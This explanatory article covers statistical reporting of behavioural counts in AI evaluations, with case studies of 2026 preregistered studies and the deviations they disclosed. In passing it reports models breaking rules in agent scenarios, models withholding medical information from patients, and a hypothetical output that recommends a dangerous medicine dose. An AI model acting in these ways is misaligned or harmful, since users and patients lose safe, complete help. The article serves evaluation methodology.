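Many researchers summarise the variation with a standard deviation. When it comes from two or three runs, it is little more than a guess. GraphPad, which makes statistics software, gives multipliers for a 95% interval around a standard deviation, assuming normally distributed data. Applied to the disclaimer counts, they give:

| Runs used | Counts | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
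|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7, 14 | 4.9 | 2.2 to 158 |
| 3 | 7, 14, 9 | 3.6 | 1.9 to 23 |
| 5 | 7, 14, 9, 11, 9 | 2.6 | 1.6 to 7.6 |

A count out of 50 can't have a standard deviation above 25, so the figure of 158 means that two runs are too few to give a useful upper limit. Two runs can also agree by chance. Runs 3 and 5 both gave 9, so a researcher with only those two would report a standard deviation of zero.

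Even five runs leave the standard deviation very uncertain. The interval from 1.6 to 7.6 includes the standard deviations of all three chance models considered earlier (1.87, 2.83 and 7.1). With so few runs, listing the counts is better than summarising them. Publishing the result for each prompt is better still, because it allows a much more precise estimate of the variation.

A report that says "10 ± 3" without a label is hard to interpret. With these five runs, the number after the sign could be any of the following:

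| Quantity | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.6 | How far a single run typically falls from the average |
| Standard error | 1.2 | How far the average of five runs typically falls from the long-run average |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.3 | A range for the long-run average |
| 95% prediction interval | 8.0 | A range for the count in the next run |

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo criticises AI companies for usually drawing error bars one standard error long, often without a label. Such bars contain the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to treat them as nearly certain to contain it. Arawjo recommends labelled 95% intervals. The usual shortcut of doubling the standard error makes these intervals too narrow when there are only a handful of runs. Here it would give a margin of 2.4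 instead of 3.3.

The prediction interval is the most useful of the four for someone about to repeat the evaluation. Blackwell and colleagues use the formula

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of $n$ runs, $s$ is their standard deviation, $n'$ is the number of future runs to be averaged, and $t$ is a multiplier that grows when $n$ is small. For one further run after these five, it gives 2 to 18, so another 14 would be no surprise. Based on runs 1 and 2 alone, it gives −67 to 88.

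Blackwell and colleagues suggest adding runs until the prediction interval is narrow enough, and report that three runs were usually sufficient at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. This advice is risky for behavioural counts because their questions had short, fixed answers, and because a researcher who stops as soon as the interval looks narrow will tend to stop when the runs happen to agree. Setting a minimum number of runs in advance reduces the second problem.

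### An interval for a single count

Sometimes there is only one run, or the researcher wants to show how little a single count can establish. If events are independent and an output can contain any number of them, the exact Poisson interval is a reasonable choice. Its lower limit is the average at which a count this high or higher would occur 2.5% of the time. Its upper limit is the average at which a count this low or lower would occur 2.5% of the time. McGill University tabulates the limits, and McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives a formula for a count of $x$:

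$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2_{0.025,\;2x}\;,\;\;\tfrac{1}{2}\chi^2_{0.975,\;2(x+1)}\right)$$

Here $\chi^2_{q,\,k}$ is the value that a chi-square variable with $k$ degrees of freedom falls below with probability $q$, which any statistics program can calculate. The interval is 2.8 to 14.4 for a count of 7 and 7.7 to 23.5 for a count of 14. These intervals are for the long-run average, and the next count can fall outside them more than 5% of the time because it has its own random variation.

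Disclaimers are different, because an output either ends with one or doesn't. For a share of outputs, the Wilson interval is better. It contains every true share $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share $\hat p$, with the standard error calculated from $p$ and not from $\hat p$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

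For 7 of 50 outputs, this gives 7% to 26%, and for 14 of 50 it gives 17% to 42%. Both intervals assume that the 50 prompts are an independent sample of the prompts the researcher cares about. For a claim about these 50 prompts only, the intervals are usually too wide, since repeats on fixed prompts vary less than the binomial formula predicts.

Neither formula works for events that come in clusters. Suppose a run has 30 hedges, five in each of six outputs and none in the other 44. The Poisson interval for 30 is 20 to 43, but it counts each hedge as separate evidence. The bootstrap avoids this by resampling whole outputs:

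1. Draw 50 outputs at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and keep all the events in each output together.
2. Add up the events.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range of the middle 95% of the totals.

For these data the range is 10 to 55, about twice as wide. It may still be slightly too narrow, since treating the six clusters as the independent events and multiplying the Poisson limits for 6 by five gives 11 to 65.

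If each prompt has several outputs, the program should draw whole prompts with all their outputs. Li and colleagues similarly resampled the 40 scenarios, keeping both versions of each together.

Their results also show why readers shouldn't compare two conditions by whether their intervals overlap. Grok 4.20 broke the rules in 62.8% of its attempts (interval 48.7% to 76.2%) and Qwen3.6-27B in 43.8% (30.0% to 57.5%). The intervals overlap, but both models faced the same scenarios, and the interval for the difference runs from 5.2 to 32.9 percentage points. A report that compares two conditions should therefore give an interval for the difference.

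### When the count is zero

A count of zero looks perfectly stable, but it doesn't show that the behaviour never occurs. If the probability of the behaviour is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 60 independent outputs is $(1-p)^{60}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

so none in 60 still allows a rate of up to about 5%. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of outputs. The 5% figure is a one-sided limit. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives about 6%, so a report should say which it uses.

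The limit depends on how many prompts the outputs came from. Suppose the 60 outputs are ten answers to each of six prompts. The average rate on those six prompts is still at most about 5%. For new prompts, however, there are only six independent observations, each a prompt that produced no event in ten tries. The limit becomes $1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39$, so as many as 39% of similar prompts could produce the behaviour at least once in ten tries.

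Li and colleagues faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.7, which broke no rules in 80 attempts. Their bootstrap gave an interval from 0% to 0%, because resampling a list of zeros can only produce zeros. They replaced this interval with an exact upper limit based on the 40 scenarios, $1 - 0.025^{1/40}$, or 8.8%. Treating the 80 attempts as independent would have given 4.5%, which is too low because the two versions of each scenario share most of their content.

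The limit rises further if the counting rule misses real cases. If a judge catches only 85% of them, zero flags in 60 outputs from separate prompts are consistent with a true rate of up to 5.7%.

Putting an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on a rate takes about 3,000 outputs without an event, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where ordinary sampling is impractical. Its method divides a rare event into stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing from each stage to the next. For example, if each of six stages has a probability of 1 in 10, the event has a probability of 1 in a million.

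They tested this only on very small models, and the event was only a particular token getting the highest score, so the method is still far from estimating how often an agent commits fraud. But their work shows another way to get a false zero. Some existing methods search for inputs that trigger the event, and if the search fails, they estimate exactly zero for an event that does happen.

### What medical trials do with secondary outcomes

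A clinical trial typically has one primary outcome and many secondary ones, and medicine has detailed rules for reporting them. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials; Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 items that every report of a randomised trial should include. The list replaces the 2010 version, and one revised item now explicitly includes any outcomes or analyses that the researchers hadn't specified in advance, with the reason for adding them.

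The companion article by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, explains each item. Several apply to behavioural counts with little change:

| CONSORT item | Equivalent for a behavioural count |
|---|---|
| Define every outcome completely | Give the counting rule, including any threshold |
| Report all planned outcomes, whether or not they are significant or interesting | Report every count in the plan |
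| Give the number analysed, the result in each group, and the effect with an interval | Give the outputs scored, the count in each condition, and the difference with an interval |
| Separate planned analyses from those added later | Label counts that the researchers noticed afterwards |
| Describe any correction for multiple tests, or say that there was none | The same |

The label matters because the same p-value is weaker evidence if the researcher picked the count for its result. The label should come with the number of other counts the researcher looked at, if known. Li and colleagues set a good example by saying that they picked a few pairs of models to compare after seeing the ranking, and by not claiming to have corrected for all 66 possible pairs.

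There is some evidence that CONSORT improves reports. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of evaluations covering 16,604 trials, in which journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 items more completely. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove cause and effect, since those journals may have been more careful anyway.

### Correcting for several tests

Suppose the plan lists five secondary counts, and each gets a p-value for the difference between the conditions. Each test adds another chance of a false positive, and two common corrections deal with this. Both start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest:

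| Secondary count | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologies | 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.010 | 1 × 0.05/5 = 0.01 |
| Questions to the user | 0.012 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | 2 × 0.05/5 = 0.02 |
| Warnings | 0.028 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 | 3 × 0.05/5 = 0.03 |
| Hedges | 0.045 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | 4 × 0.05/5 = 0.04 |
| Disclaimers | 0.37 | 0.05/1 = 0.05 | 5 × 0.05/5 = 0.05 |

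Holm's method works down the list and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Apologies and questions pass, but warnings and every count below them fail. The method keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%, however the counts are correlated. For example, if three of the five counts have no real difference, at least three counts remain on the list when the method reaches the first of those three, so the threshold is at most 0.05/3. The chance that any of three such p-values falls below 0.05/3 is at most 5%.

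Benjamini and Hochberg's method accepts every row down to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. Here that row is warnings, so three counts pass. Questions would still have passed with a p-value of 0.025, above its own threshold of 0.02, because warnings did. The method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. At a threshold of 0.03, five counts with no real difference would produce $5 \times 0.03 = 0.15$ false positives on average, which is 5% of the three accepted. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation, which is common among counts from the same outputs.

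Without a correction, four of the five counts would pass. Holm's method suits a report that will present each accepted count as a finding. Benjamini and Hochberg's method suits a search through many counts for those worth studying further, where a few false positives do little harm. Neither method turns a secondary count into the primary metric or fixes invalid p-values. A Poisson test that ignores clustering gives p-values that are too small, and they usually remain too small after correction.

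It is often better to skip the test and label the count descriptive. Hopewell and colleagues allow this for outcomes, such as harms, where a trial has too little statistical power. Tests of rare behaviours often have too little power as well. With ten secondary counts, Holm's first threshold is 0.005. To get a p-value below that in a paired test with one output per prompt, at least nine prompts must differ between the conditions, all in the same direction. If only four prompts show the behaviour, no result could be significant. A test is also misleading when nobody recorded how many counts the researcher looked at, because the correction needs that number.

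### Sentences about 7 and 14

Suppose the researcher has only runs 1 and 2, with nothing changed between them. The same two numbers can produce very different sentences:

| Misleading | Honest |
|---|---|
| "Disclaimers doubled in the second run." | "Disclaimers appeared in 7 of 50 outputs in one run and 14 of 50 in another, with the same prompts and settings." |
| "The model adds a disclaimer to 14% of its answers." | "The model added a disclaimer to 14% of its answers in one run and 28% in the other." |
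| "The model adds disclaimers to up to 28% of its answers." | "The average over both runs was 21%, and two runs are too few to say how much the rate varies." |

A rise from 1 output in 50 to 2 in 50 is correctly described as a doubling, but "doubled" makes a chance difference sound like a real change. Hopewell and colleagues ask for both relative and absolute differences, because doctors and the public tend to overestimate an effect when they see only the relative one.

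Suppose the 14 came from a run with the added instruction, and each condition was run only once. "The instruction doubled the number of disclaimers" is then a stronger claim on the same weak evidence. "The instruction had no effect on disclaimers (p = 0.19)" is just as unjustified. If the events are independent, an exact 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.75 to 5.9. The evidence would support a sentence such as "Disclaimers appeared in 7 of 50 outputs without the instruction and 14 of 50 with it, in one run of each, which is compatible with anything from a modest fall to a nearly sixfold rise."

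### A model results paragraph

In the full version of the invented study, the researcher runs each condition five times. The results could read as follows:

> The instruction increased refusals, the primary metric. The model refused an average of 6.2 of 50 requests per run without the instruction and 9.8 with it, a difference of 7.2 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 12.8; preregistered sign-flip test, p = 0.012). Disclaimers, a planned secondary count, varied widely between runs. The number of outputs that ended with one was 7, 14, 9, 11 and 9 without the instruction, and 12, 8, 15, 10 and 13 with it. The average was 1.6 higher with the instruction (95% interval −2.3 to 5.5). This interval assumes that run totals are roughly normal and applies only to these 50 prompts. The results do not show whether the instruction affects disclaimers. Without the instruction, the model reached its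 token budget in 12 of 250 outputs and generated 302,000 tokens. With it, the model reached the budget in 15 of 250 outputs and generated 318,000 tokens.

The main conclusion comes from the primary test, so the disclaimer counts could not have changed it. The individual counts are still worth reporting. A researcher with only the first run of each condition would have reported a rise in disclaimers from 7 to 12, and one with only the second would have reported a fall from 14 to 8.

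### An unstable count can hide a real effect

Some researchers make the opposite mistake and dismiss a count as noise because it varies. Hopewell and colleagues warn against reading a non-significant result as evidence that two treatments are equivalent, and recommend checking whether the interval includes an important effect. The interval for disclaimers in the paragraph above does include one, since it extends to 5.5 extra outputs per run, which would raise the rate from 20% to 31%.

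In Li and colleagues' comparison of older and newer models, the share of attempts that broke the rules fell by 5.4 percentage points between GLM-4.6 and GLM-5.1, with an interval from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 9.3. That share alone could be misread as showing no change. Judges also rated the severity of each attempt from 0 to 5, and the average fell from 1.96 to 0.92, with an interval for the fall of 0.59 to 1.48. Severity was a secondary metric and this was one of nine model families, so the result needs some caution, but it is hard to reconcile with no change.

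Variation can also be part of the effect. Renor's reminder caused no loops on most tasks, but on two tasks the agent repeated hundreds of calls when given the reminder. Averaging over tasks, or testing that average, reveals little of this pattern, but listing the count for each task makes it obvious.

If the effect on disclaimers matters, the researcher can plan a study large enough to detect it. Detecting a true difference of 1.6 outputs per run with 80% power would take about 44 runs per condition, by the earlier formula for the number of runs. The standard deviation used in that estimate comes from only five runs per condition, so the number needed could be considerably higher or lower.

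### One serious event

Suppose one of the study's 500 outputs tells a user to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, and it came from a run with the instruction. One such output with the instruction and none without it can't show that the instruction caused it, and any test would give a p-value of 1. The researcher should report it anyway, because readers deciding whether to use the model need to know that it can happen.

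Medical researchers report harms this way. Hopewell and colleagues ask for all harms in each group and strongly discourage any threshold for which ones to include. If researchers looked for a harm systematically, they should report it even when the count is zero. One example they recommend is a table from a trial of malaria drugs in pregnancy, which lists maternal deaths in the three groups as 1 of 1,553, 2 of 1,561 and 3 of 1,557. These counts are far too small to compare the drugs, but it would be wrong to omit them.

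The report of such an event should include the prompt, the relevant part of the output, the model version and settings, and how the researcher found the event, since that determines the denominator. If a program or person checked all 500 outputs, the count is 1 in 500, but if the researcher read only 60, it is 1 in 60, and the other 440 may contain more. Hopewell and colleagues similarly ask researchers to separate harms they looked for systematically from those that came up in other ways.

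McMaster University's table gives Poisson limits of 0.025 and 5.57 for 1 event. In 500 independent outputs, these limits correspond to rates of about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. Parulekar and Liu point out that heavy use can make rare failures almost certain to occur eventually. If a service handled a million similar requests a day, these rates would mean between about 50 and 11,000 dangerous answers daily, and even the lower figure would worry most developers.

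The researcher can learn more by sending the same prompt another 1,000 times. If 30 of the new outputs give the dangerous advice, the problem is largely specific to that prompt and easy to reproduce. If none do, the rate on that prompt is probably below 0.3%. The researcher should exclude the original output from this estimate, because it was the reason for choosing the prompt.

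## What happened when studies fixed their metrics in advance?

Researchers who fix their metrics in advance still change them, misread their own rules, and find out too late that a measure doesn't work. Several studies from 2026 disclose such problems in detail. Having a plan didn't prevent the problems, but it let readers see what had changed and usually work out whether the changes affected the conclusion.

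### A gain of four tasks, then a loss of five

In the test by Renor, a coding agent's software shortened the conversation when space ran low, a step called compaction, and then reminded the agent of its last finding. The agent solved four more of the first 48 tasks with this reminder than without it. Renor then registered a separate test on 50 new tasks, and the difference reversed:

| Tasks | Solved with reminder | Solved without | Solved only with / only without | Difference | p-value |
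|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 48 (primary) | 29 | 25 | 5 / 1 | +8.3 points | 0.22 |
| 50 new tasks | 18 | 23 | 1 / 6 | −10.0 points | 0.125 |
| All 98 (secondary) | 47 | 48 | 6 / 7 | −1.0 points | 1.0 |

Renor decided to add the 50 tasks after seeing the first result. It tested the new tasks separately and treated the combined figure as secondary. Pooling the new tasks with the first 48 and testing again would have given the study a second chance at a significant result.

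Renor also ran the first 48 tasks again without the reminder. Nine of them changed between solved and unsolved, and the total rose from 25 to 28, compared with 29 in the run with the reminder. The 28 included all five tasks that the agent had first solved only with the reminder. By the earlier rule, nine changed tasks imply a standard deviation of about 3 for the difference between two totals, so the gain of 4 with the reminder is unremarkable.

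The 95% interval for all 98 tasks runs from a loss of 8.3 points to a gain of 6.3. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for this model and this kind of reminder, but a small benefit or harm is still possible.

### Five minutes before the results

Renor acknowledges in its abstract that its primary metric deviated from the original preregistration. The final version pooled the first run of all 48 tasks. According to the project's change log, Renor settled on this version five minutes before saving the first results to the repository.

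That is uncomfortably close, and the time at which a researcher saves results doesn't show when they first looked at them. But this change can hardly have produced the finding, because the reminder made no measurable difference. A registered alternative, which averaged all available runs of each task, supports the same conclusion, with a gain of 5.2 points and an interval from −3.1 to 12.5.

The treatment had also changed. In Renor's original design, the agent would write its own notes and ask for them later, but it wrote none in six trial runs. The plan's fallback was to insert the reminder automatically. Without the trial runs, the study would have compared an agent that had no memory with an agent whose memory was empty.

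### Repeats per compaction

The main secondary count was the number of repeated tool calls per compaction. Renor had split the first 48 tasks between two cloud services, Modal and Kaggle, and the differences between the agent with and without the reminder pointed in opposite directions:

| Difference in repeats per compaction | Modal | Kaggle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| As registered | +8.54 | −4.45 | +0.30 |
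| Without resubmissions after a successful patch | +0.21 | −2.26 | −1.35 |

The two loops, of 441 and 385 identical calls, were both on Modal with the reminder, and the increase on Modal almost disappears without them. Kaggle's only loop was in a run without the reminder, which made the reminder look better than it was.

On Kaggle alone the p-value was 0.019. A researcher who had used only Kaggle could have reported that reminders make agents repeat themselves less, while one who had used only Modal would have suspected the opposite. Renor had registered the pooled figure, so neither platform's result could become the main finding. The pooled interval ran from −4.50 to 5.98.

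The registered measure's denominator was also a problem. The reminder and its instructions made every request longer. On Modal, the agent's first request had a median of 3,966 tokens with the reminder and 2,311 without it. Longer requests fill the available space sooner, so the number of compactions rose from 23 to 45 on Modal and from 71 to 77 on Kaggle.

Suppose an agent makes 12 repeated calls and its history is compacted twice, which gives 6 repeats per compaction. If the reminder causes two more compactions, the rate halves to 3 even though the agent still makes 12 repeated calls.

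Renor therefore also counted repeats per task. Without the resubmissions, the reminder lowered this count by 0.98 on average, with an interval from a fall of 3.17 to a rise of 1.02. This is little evidence of a real reduction. Anyone registering a rate should also register the raw count if the treatment can change the denominator.

### Twenty-three extra tests

The checks on the denominator were among 23 tests that Renor added after seeing the data. The paper reports all 23 p-values, five of which are below 0.05. If none of the differences were real, about one p-value would be expected to fall below 0.05, but many of the tests are variations on the same quantity, so false positives would tend to occur together. None of the p-values is below the corrected threshold of 0.0022 (0.05 divided by 23).

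The smallest p-value, 0.0088, came from Modal, where some of the agent's raw internal reasoning leaked into its output in 6 of 16 runs with the reminder and none of the 16 runs without it. Renor wrote this pattern down as a hypothesis, and wrote a program to test it, before looking at Kaggle's results with the reminder. On Kaggle, the leak occurred in 5 of 32 runs in each condition. A second pattern from Modal, that the reminder causes more compactions before the agent first submits a patch, was also not significant on Kaggle (p = 0.16).

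Renor lists 23 tests, so readers can see that the leak on Modal was the most extreme result, and the Kaggle runs suggest that it had little to do with the reminder. If Renor had reported only the leak, readers would have seen a striking side effect with a small p-value.

### One clause and four headline numbers

A plan can also be ambiguous, or seem so to the person applying it. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, to check whether each claim rested on enough test questions. Compression here mostly means storing a model's weights as less precise numbers. The number of questions needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, which is the largest loss that counts as negligible, so halving the margin quadruples the number needed.

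Singh's frozen plan set a margin of 2 percentage points. It added that the audit would also use a claim's own margin "when it states one". The number of claims with too few questions then changed several times:

| How Singh applied the rule | Claims with too few questions |
|---|---|
| Margin of 2 points for every claim | 1 of 12 |
| Largest difference each source had reported, used as its margin | 5 |
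| The same, after setting aside a claim about image captions | 4 |
| Margin of 2 points for every claim, recalculated | 1 of 11 |

The figure of 4 was public for ten days before Singh withdrew it. None of the sources had stated a margin, so the extra clause never applied. Singh had instead used each source's largest measured difference as the margin, but a developer who measures a loss of 0.15 points hasn't claimed that any larger loss would matter. A margin of 0.15 points requires about 178 times as many questions as a margin of 2 points, so, unsurprisingly, more claims failed.

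The mistaken reading made the audit's finding more dramatic, and researchers are most likely to err in that direction. Singh could later show that the reading was wrong, rather than one of several acceptable ones, because the original wording was on file. Correcting the image-caption claim also removed the audit's largest apparent shortfall, a factor of 38. The one claim still flagged is borderline. It is based on 1,838 questions when the calculation requires 2,010, and it would pass if the two models disagreed on 11.8% of questions instead of the assumed 13%.

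Another of Singh's rules needed no interpretation. Singh compressed four models with two popular methods, each of which uses a small random sample of text to adjust the compressed model. Singh repeated this with five different samples and tested the compressed models on two benchmarks. Under the plan, the hypothesis would count as supported if the better-scoring method changed with the sample in at least 3 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark, or if a second numerical criterion held in at least 4. The better-scoring method changed in 5, so the hypothesis counted as supported.

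The plan also helped expose faults in the software. Singh rewrote part of the analysis from the text of the plan, without reusing the original program, and every recalculated figure matched. But the original program had left out many comparisons that the plan required, which rerunning it would not have revealed. Fixing this omission and a second fault raised the number of comparisons from 1,254 to 1,807.

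Researchers can catch much of this ambiguity by writing the analysis program and running it on made-up results before they freeze the plan. Singh would then have had to decide what the program should do when a source states no margin.

### Three seeds, one result

*The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026) tested a scheduling rule meant to stop an automated software-testing agent from repeating itself. Each run had a budget of 60 steps, and the primary metric was the share of steps that repeated an earlier choice of tool and web address. The preregistered pilot used four target programs with three random seeds each, giving 12 pairs of runs, one with the rule and one without.

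Three pairs were tied and the new rule did better in the other nine. If the rule made no difference, the chance of all nine going its way would be

$$\frac{1}{2^9} \approx 0.002$$

However, on three of the four targets, all three seeds gave exactly the same share of repeated steps, so those runs were not independent repeats. Counting each target once leaves three untied results and a p-value of $1/2^3$, or 0.125. Merging only the identical runs leaves five untied results and a p-value of $1/2^5$, or 0.031.

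The same nine pairs give p-values of 0.002, 0.031 or 0.125, depending on what counts as one observation. Moutesidis reports all three and treats the target as the unit in the later tests, as the plan required. The pilot's small p-value was not good evidence that the rule works on other targets, but a reader who saw only "9 of 9, p = 0.002" could not have known this.

The first follow-up used nine new targets with one seed each. Seven were tied, and the other two favoured the new rule. The plan required at least five untied targets, so there was no verdict. Two untied targets could not have given a p-value below 0.25 anyway.

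For the second follow-up, Moutesidis picked ten targets on which the agent had used its whole budget in a screening run. Two made the software hang and were excluded before anyone looked at the results. The new rule did better on six of the remaining eight and tied on two, which gives a p-value of $1/2^6$, or 0.016. On one target, the number of repeated steps fell from 51 to 18.

This is reasonable evidence for targets like these, but its strength depends on the exclusions. If both excluded targets had differed in the opposite direction, the p-value would have been between about 0.02 and 0.37, depending on the size of their differences. The result also provides no evidence about targets on which the agent runs out of things to try before it runs out of steps, as happened with seven of the nine targets in the first follow-up.

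### Planned and performed, side by side

Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, tested whether models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. Six models answered 60 clinical scenarios, ten times each, for 3,600 responses. Another stage of the study scored responses from 0 to 4 for how much important information they left out. An appendix sets each registered analysis next to the one that Gringras performed. These are the most important differences:

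| Registered | Performed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the detailed scoring to every response in the main run and leave out pilot data | Scored 245 main-run responses and added 540 from a pilot | 69% of the scores come from data that the plan excluded |
| Test each model's average per scenario, without empty responses | Tested individual responses and gave empty ones the worst score | All six models show substantial omissions, instead of five |
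| Test the gap between patients and doctors for each model | Did so and added a test of the average gap | Three of five models pass after correction; the average has p = 0.003 |
| Revise the scoring prompt if agreement with physicians is below 0.60 | Did not run this check | Nobody knows whether the prompt needed revising |

The empty responses all came from GPT-5.2, and 85 of its 86 in the main run had used the entire limit of 2,048 tokens without producing visible text. Counting empty responses as the worst possible omission gave the model an average score of 1.13, compared with 0.64 without them. It also made GPT-5.2 appear to withhold more from doctors than from patients (a gap of −0.52), whereas without the empty responses it withheld more from patients (+0.41).

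Both ways of counting are defensible. A doctor who gets an empty page has received no help, but an empty page isn't evidence that the model withheld anything deliberately. Because Gringras had registered the exclusion, readers can see that the sixth positive result, for GPT-5.2, depends on departing from it. Under the registered analysis, the p-value is 0.08.

The missing check on the scoring is more serious. Two physicians graded 100 responses, but only seven of these also had a detailed score. On those seven, the detailed scores averaged 1.43, while the two physicians' grades averaged 0.14 and 0.00. The sample is very small and the physicians used a different scoring guide, but the registered check would have tested for this kind of gap.

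The main finding holds in a weaker form. The average gap between patients and doctors was 0.38 in the detailed scoring and 0.22 when judged by Gemini 3 Flash, a separate judge that agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 had done the detailed scoring and so had graded its own answers. Its gap fell from 0.65 to 0.06.

### A word list that nobody froze

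A planned count can fail because its counting rule is incomplete. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) studied two models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals, and asked whether the editing also changed how they make decisions. The models made 21,600 predictions of whether a share price would rise or fall, each with a stated confidence and a sentence arguing against the decision.

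One preregistered prediction was that the edited models would use fewer words of doubt in that sentence. The plan required Fafuła to save the word list before the run, but the file didn't exist until afterwards. Fafuła therefore demoted the count to exploratory and reported it with several lists. These are the rates per 100 words:

| Words counted | Gemma, original | Gemma, edited | Qwen, original | Qwen, edited |
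|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, such as "risk" or "doubt" | 3.68 | 2.73 | 3.46 | 1.29 |
| Concessions, such as "although" | 0.79 | 2.18 | 1.29 | 2.28 |
| Both | 4.47 | 4.90 | 4.74 | 3.57 |

For Gemma, the result depends on which expressions are on the list. Its edited version expresses less doubt if only words of uncertainty count, but more if concessions count too. The 95% interval for each of these differences excludes zero, so more data would not settle which list is right. A researcher who wrote the list after seeing the outputs could have chosen one that confirmed the prediction or one that contradicted it.

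Another prediction failed because of its threshold. Fafuła had planned to compare how often the models gave a confidence of 0.45 or less, but none of the four versions did so in more than 0.2% of its decisions. With a threshold of 0.60, chosen afterwards, Gemma's share rose from 16% to 30% after the editing, although Fafuła had predicted a fall. Fafuła reports the prediction as unconfirmed and the new threshold as exploratory. A small pilot with the final set-up would have shown that confidence scores rarely fell as low as 0.45.

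### One missing list, twelve demoted claims

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) set a stricter rule for deviations than any of these studies, under which they demoted all their results in one of four experiments. That experiment tested whether programs that search automatically for better prompts neglect the rarer of two answers when most of their examples have the more common one.

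In their plan, Xu and Chen promised to list the digital fingerprints of every request and save the list to the repository before the first call of the replication stage. Their software instead created and saved the fingerprints just before each batch of calls. They disclosed this in an addendum before that stage began, but didn't record it as a deviation. After they had read the results, the AI coding agent Codex reviewed the work and pointed out that their rules counted the change as a deviation, and that any recorded deviation made every claim in the experiment purely descriptive.

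Xu and Chen accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers in the report stayed the same and only the labels changed. Before the rerun, 5 of the 12 claims had met their criteria. In one comparison, prompts found with balanced examples identified 74.9% of the rarer cases, compared with 57.6% for prompts found with lopsided examples. The interval for the difference, from 1.9 to 32.6 points, still excludes zero, but Xu and Chen no longer draw a conclusion from it.

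The rule was too blunt, because it treated a missing list of fingerprints like a change of metric after seeing the data. The missing list can't have changed any answer, since the software saved every request before sending it. Xu and Chen were still right to apply the rule, because relaxing it once they knew that five claims had succeeded would have defeated its purpose. They acknowledge that they also adopted the strict reading after seeing the results, but doing so meant giving up their positive claims, so they are unlikely to have chosen it for convenience.

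Deciding in advance which deviations affect which claims would have been better. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, did something similar for failed predictions. For each main claim, it fixed a direction, a numerical range and the wording to use if the claim failed. The researchers then scored the final test data only once. Three claims failed, and the paper reports them as failures.

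### Who keeps the record

Readers can rely on a plan only if they know it existed before the results. A public registry such as the Open Science Framework records the date independently. A researcher's own Git repository is weaker evidence, because Git lets users set a commit's date.

Xu and Chen registered their fourth experiment with the Open Science Framework, but the dates of their first three plans are recorded only in a private repository. They published a fingerprint of each plan, so readers can check that the published file is the one they froze, but not when they froze it. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) lists every preregistered analysis and recorded deviation in a table, but withholds the identifiers of the repository entries to keep its authors anonymous, so nobody else can check the dates yet.

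Sometimes readers can't see the full list of changes to a study's plan. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a preregistered audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, describes its main deviations and offers a list of the smaller ones on request. The researchers had also planned to deposit their log of disputed cases, but it too is available only on request.

Records can also be incomplete or contradict each other. Gringras didn't keep the detailed records for the 245 main-run responses, so some of the results can't be recalculated from the released data. In earlier versions of the paper, Gringras had also matched scores from one set of responses with scores from another. Matching them correctly raised the measured agreement between the two judges only from 0.045 to 0.053, where 0 means no better than chance. Leaving out the empty responses then lowered it to 0.014. In the final test by Moutesidis, the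 preserved output contains the p-value of 0.016, but according to the project's written record, nobody calculated it. The analysis program also labelled the test incomplete, because it was still set up for ten targets.

Outside review was also limited. No second person checked how Singh's audit classified its sources. In Moutesidis's study, the reviewer who approved the exclusions was a separate AI-assisted session directed by the same author. Such a session can catch mistakes, as Codex did for Xu and Chen, but it may miss the same ones as the session it checks.

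Most of these researchers disclosed something that weakened their results, which makes it unlikely that they invented the records. But they kept the logs themselves, so any deviation they didn't notice or chose to leave out would be missing from them.

These are also only a handful of studies, many by one or two people, on subjects as different as medical advice and share prices. None of them compared research with a plan to similar research without one, so they can't show how many false findings the plans prevented. They aren't typical either, because a researcher who quietly abandons a plan doesn't report deviating from it. Goldacre and colleagues found undisclosed changes in medical trials only because they checked the published outcomes against the registered ones.
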